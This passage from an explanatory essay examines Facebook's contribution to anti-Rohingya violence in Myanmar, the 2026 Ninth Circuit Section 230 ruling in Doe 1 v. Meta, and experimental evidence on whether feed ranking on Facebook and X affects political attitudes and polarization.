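Persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook. For decades the state had restricted their movement and their access to schools and hospitals. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, mobs and security forces killed many Rohingya and other Muslims in Rakhine, and some 127,000 people were still living in camps five years later. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, noted inflammatory posts at the time but thought internet use was too low for them to have been decisive. Inflammatory language also appeared in state media, including a November 2016 opinion piece in a state newspaper that described the Rohingya as "human fleas".

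The military then brought its propaganda to Facebook. A 2018 New York Times investigation, which Amnesty International cites, found that hundreds of military personnel had set up fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya. The campaign had been running for about five years. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, also posted openly. By the end of 2017 his official page had over 1.3 million followers and his office's page over 2.7 million. A page's followers would also see its posts in a chronological feed, so much of this propaganda would have reached them without the ranking. But Rio found that the military and nationalist monks also used clickbait headlines, tagged many accounts and asked for likes and shares, apparently to gain prominence in the feed. If these tactics worked, the ranking increased the effect of the military's campaign.

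Facebook had very few people who could read what users in Myanmar were posting. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, in Dublin. According to a book on the company by two journalists, it had five in April 2018, for 18 million users, although Facebook told US legislators that June that it had added "dozens more" over two years. The UN mission reported one post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor, and commenters were demanding his death. Facebook replied each time that the post did not break its rules. A contact inside the company eventually had it removed, but the mission later found at least 16 copies.

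Facebook was also the main or only source of online news for many people, and years of censorship had left them with little experience of judging what they read there. Its private messages, which no feed algorithm ranks, could cause panic on their own. In September 2017, separate chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims of an attack by the other group. Mobs attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns.

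These causes are compatible with Amnesty's conclusion that Meta contributed, because the company chose how many moderators to hire and how to enter the market. They are a greater problem for the claim about ranking, because they would all have existed with a chronological feed too.

A study of Rwanda that Amnesty cites compared villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred with villages that could not, and estimated that killings were 65 to 77% higher where people could listen. A similar study to measure the effect of Facebook's ranking would compare places in Myanmar where people saw a ranked feed with similar places where they saw an unranked one. Amnesty cites no such comparison. The Rwandan result supports the idea that propaganda can increase killing, but the radio broadcasts involved no ranking.

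In 2018 the UN mission called the role of social media "significant" and the link between hate speech and real-world violence "more than circumstantial". It did not try to measure how much Facebook had contributed, but asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. That is hard to establish, as activity in one nationalist group of 55,000 members shows. Interactions with its posts rose by 200% around the armed group's attacks of August 2017, so events were driving engagement while the posts may have been increasing support for the army.

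### What Meta admits

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy. BSR found that Facebook had become "a useful platform for those seeking to incite violence", but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". Facebook conceded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence.

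Facebook admitted failing to stop other people from misusing its platform, but did not say that its own software had spread the hatred. BSR did not examine the ranking algorithms, and some human rights experts criticised this omission. Facebook's remedies also focused on misuse by others. It hired more Burmese speakers, banned Min Aung Hlaing and other officers in 2018, and banned the military as a whole after the 2021 coup. When Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to prevent its algorithms from amplifying hatred, the company declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

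### Why US courts have not tested the facts

One of those lawsuits could have made internal records from before 2017 public. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion, arguing that Facebook's design made it a defective product. The trial court dismissed the case because they had sued too late. On 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, but on the ground that Section 230 barred the claims. At that stage, judges assume plausible allegations are true and ask whether the law would allow the claim, so neither court examined evidence of what the ranking did.

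The opinion explains the refugees' theory with two imaginary posts by the same user. One is a recipe for a traditional Rohingya fish curry, and the other falsely claims that the Rohingya are conspiring to harm Buddhists. The conspiracy post attracts more shares, arguments and angry reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, who respond in turn. The user notices the response and posts more conspiracy theories instead of recipes. Haugen makes the same argument, including the point that ranking affects what people write.

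Section 230 covers what users post, but the refugees said they were challenging Facebook's design. The court replied that the alleged harm came from the content of the posts, and that under its earlier decisions, matching users with content is part of publishing, even when users have not asked for it. It distinguished an earlier case about a Snapchat speed filter, which could go ahead because the danger came from the filter itself, not from another user's post. The refugees also complained that people could report posts only in English. A 2025 decision by the same court had left open the possibility of claims about reporting tools, but the refugees' lawyers did not pursue the point in their reply, so the court treated it as forfeited.

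The judges also found that Facebook had not helped to create the unlawful content, partly because nobody had plausibly alleged that its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts. This finding matters under Section 230, but it does not address the refugees' factual claim that Facebook's proxy objective, engagement, rewarded hatred, which they made without alleging that Facebook preferred hatred.

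All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, wrote that if precedent did not bind her, she would limit "publisher" to traditional work such as deciding whether to publish, alter or withdraw content, and would exclude recommendations. She urged the full court to reconsider, and pointed to a 2024 decision in which another appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Judge Nelson agreed that courts had let companies use the law as a defense against too many kinds of claims. He suggested that algorithms tailored to each user are more clearly outside its protection than ones that promote whatever gets the most engagement, but Berzon saw no reason to distinguish them. Even under a narrower reading, the refugees would have to overcome the objection that they sued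 too late, and then prove that the design caused their injuries.

Section 230 does not bind courts abroad. In April 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case accusing Meta of promoting hateful posts during the war in northern Ethiopia. One petitioner is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him, so the court may have to consider how Facebook's algorithms handled particular posts.

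## Whether feed ranking changes political attitudes

A feed ranking could show people many hostile posts without changing their political views. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate blames social media for too much. They list three common mistakes: believing that people on average see a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for that exposure, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization.

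The argument for this view starts with how little politics people see on Facebook. In the summer of 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of what the median adult American user saw, and news 6.7%, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). Most people get the bulk of their information from television or people they know. Their attitudes are also "very sticky", says the researcher Neil Malhotra in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*.

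Even messages designed to persuade seem to have little effect. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes an experiment that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political knowledge. A large effect from the order of ordinary posts would therefore be surprising.

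### The 2020 election studies

The advertising experiment was part of the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a joint project of Meta and outside academics that published its first four papers in July 2023. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others. The academics designed the studies with Meta's researchers, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

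Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data. Meta also wrote the code that processed the raw platform records, and the academics reviewed that code. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. But according to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics works, Meta funded the chronological-feed study and supplied 12 of its co-authors.

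The project also appointed an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes his judgment that the studies were rigorous and transparent, but that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics could report whatever they found, but they could study only the questions Meta had agreed to.

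Three of the four papers report experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users. The researchers recruited adult US users in August and September 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, they changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group, left the ranking unchanged for a control group, and surveyed both groups.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave people the chronological feed that Haugen would later recommend, and ran the same test on Instagram. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had found contained a lot of misinformation. Nyhan and colleagues moved down all posts from friends, groups and pages that appeared to share the user's politics, including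 nonpolitical posts.

The table shows how each change affected what people saw on Facebook. It draws on Iyer's primer, the papers, and *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from Tucker's research centre, CSMaP.

| | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −21% | −5% | No significant change |
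| Political content | +15.2% | Nearly −20% | Slightly less |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | −30.6% | −28% |
| Share from like-minded sources (control group: 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from opposing sources (control group: 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues counted untrustworthy sources differently from the other two papers, so the figures in that row are only roughly comparable.

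None of the three changes had a detectable effect on people's positions on political issues or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Facebook's ranking showed people nearly twice as much uncivil content as the chronological feed did, which is direct evidence from Facebook for Haugen's claim that the ranking amplified hostility. But the chronological feed, her proposed remedy, also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.4%, which counts against it. If Facebook sorted posts only by time, it would lose the ability to demote sources that fact-checkers have repeatedly found publishing false claims. People with the chronological feed also spent less time on Facebook, and Malhotra suggests that people who find a feed dull may turn to cable television or internet forums that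 are just as polarizing.

Removing reshares also cut the political news in participants' feeds by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about recent events. When the researchers weighted the results to represent all Facebook users, they could no longer distinguish this drop in knowledge from zero.

In the like-minded experiment, posts from opposing sources filled less than half the space that opened up. The rest went to sources with no clear leaning. Participants also became more likely to respond to each like-minded post they still saw, so a ranking based on predicted engagement would tend to push such posts back up.

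The fourth paper, an observational study by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, tracked 640,000 links to political news among 208 million US users from September 2020 to the end of January 2021. For each link, the study compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it and those who responded to it. Liberal and conservative audiences became more separate at each step. The ranking, the choices of friends and the habits of users all affect who sees a link, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. The study also did not measure attitudes. Of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals, as AFP reported in Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.

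### How much the null results rule out

A null result means that researchers could not distinguish an effect from zero, and how much it rules out depends on how small an effect they could have detected. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main measures, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero. For affective polarization, the smallest effect they could reliably detect in their sample was 0.019. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or weak digital skills, was statistically significant.

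These are tight limits for a social science experiment, so three months of a different feed probably doesn't change the average American's politics by much. But few experts should have expected a large change in that time. The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports that its author had forecast effects of 0.02 standard deviations or less, about the size that would be hard to detect in these experiments.

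Tom Cunningham makes a related argument in Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*. He puts the experiments' effects on affective polarization at under 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. If ranking had caused a fifth of that rise, or 0.22, at a steady rate over ten years, three months of ranking would have added about 0.0055. Even if a different feed undid the damage as fast as ranking had caused it, the effect would be less than a third of the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could detect. Cunningham concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarization, though he doubts for other reasons that it did.

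If ranking causes damage over years, recent Facebook users might react differently from long-time users. Nyhan and colleagues checked for this difference and found no evidence of it. This gives the sceptics some support, but the study had no group of new users whose feeds the researchers could control from the start.

A longer experiment of the same kind would still miss some effects, because only the participants' feeds changed. Their friends still saw ranked feeds and reshared posts from them, and publishers and politicians had no reason to post differently for a few thousand volunteers. Jonah Peretti and the Polish party said the ranking changed what people produce. Any such change would reach the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing them would not reveal its effect on politics, however large.

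The sample and setting also limit the results. Only about 1.3% of users who saw the invitation signed up, and they used Facebook much more than average. The experiments ran in one country, in the last weeks of a bitter campaign and in its aftermath, when opinions may be especially hard to move. They provide little evidence about a country as new to the internet as Myanmar was in 2017. Nyhan and colleagues tested a reduction in like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, not an increase, which might have had a stronger effect.

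General questions about attitudes may also be the wrong way to measure the effects of feed ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that surveys detect more when they ask people about specific experiences with content, and that such experiences may add up over time.

By about the time the experiments began, Facebook had softened the MSI formula that Haugen criticised. The null results therefore apply to the ranking used in late 2020, and the original version of MSI never had a comparable public test.

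### The emergency measures and Meta's reading

The ranking also changed during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Because of these changes, the control group in the study by Guess and colleagues used a version of Facebook with unusually little misinformation for part of the study. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

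Using a separate Meta dataset of links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views. In the chronological-feed experiment, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of this gap, and that readers might wrongly attribute it to Facebook's normal ranking.

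A rough calculation suggests that the measures would not account for all of the difference between the feeds. If they had cut untrustworthy content by 24% for the whole three months, then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. The measures began almost six weeks into the experiment. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and most of the measures' exact dates and effects are not public.

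Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but that caveat would not have told readers that the comparison had changed partway through. If the emergency measures also made the ranked feed less inflammatory, switching it off would have made less difference, and the experiment could have missed an effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking on political attitudes.

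Meta drew a broader conclusion from the project than the results support. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" or meaningfully affect political attitudes. Some of the academics who had run the studies disagreed with Meta's interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. The word "alone" makes Clegg's claim hard to refute, since hardly anyone thinks Facebook's features are the only cause. The experiments also tested the effect of removing a feature for people who had used it for years, which is different from testing whether the feature had helped form their views.

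The same dispute returned in July 2026 with another paper from the project. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods and found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of this content. Even the heaviest consumers showed no detectable change, though the estimates for them are less precise.

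In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu praises the experiment but warns against using it to exonerate the platforms. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, during a period when the emergency measures were already cleaning up everyone's feed. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so misleading posts that nobody had checked counted as trustworthy.

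### Experiments that changed attitudes

Researchers have since found ways to alter feeds without a platform's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers re-sorted the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, and showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more.

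Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. So the kind of post that Milli and colleagues found Twitter's ranking amplifies can change how people feel about their opponents within days, during a campaign. But Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, while switching to a chronological feed changes many other things at once. Ten days is also too short to know whether the shift would grow or fade.

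For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to keep to either X's own ranked feed or its chronological feed. They assigned the feeds at random, and the experiment lasted about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the users were already using the chronological feed.

Among those who started on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

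The accounts people followed may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so much of the content the algorithm had led them to stayed in their feeds. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments turned the ranking off after it had already changed which accounts people followed.

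This explanation is tentative because people had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those who preferred chronological order may simply be easier to influence, although adjusting for age, education and other background differences did not remove the contrast. X's algorithm also inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow, whereas Facebook's feed in 2020 consisted mostly of posts from friends, groups and pages that users had chosen. The explanation may therefore fit today's Facebook, with its recommended posts, better than the Facebook that Guess and colleagues studied.

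Studies that took people off Facebook fit this explanation, since leaving the site also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In a 2020 experiment, deactivation reduced reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold.

In a newer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives to the rankings used by Facebook, X and Reddit. They recruited 9,386 American users and altered their desktop feeds through a browser extension from September 2024 to February 2025. One alternative moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

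Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it has typically grown in two and a half years. The two alternatives described above had the clearest effects on polarization, reducing it by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Support for political violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

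An effect of 0.027 is barely larger than the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected, so this result differs less from the 2020 null results than it seems to. The finding is also fragile, because this study tested ten main outcomes and this one only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The experiment changed all three platforms at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from Facebook.

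Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. Their extension could not reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave publishers and politicians no reason to write differently. For a company that ranks by engagement, the drawbacks were small and uneven. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of two alternatives, the one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.
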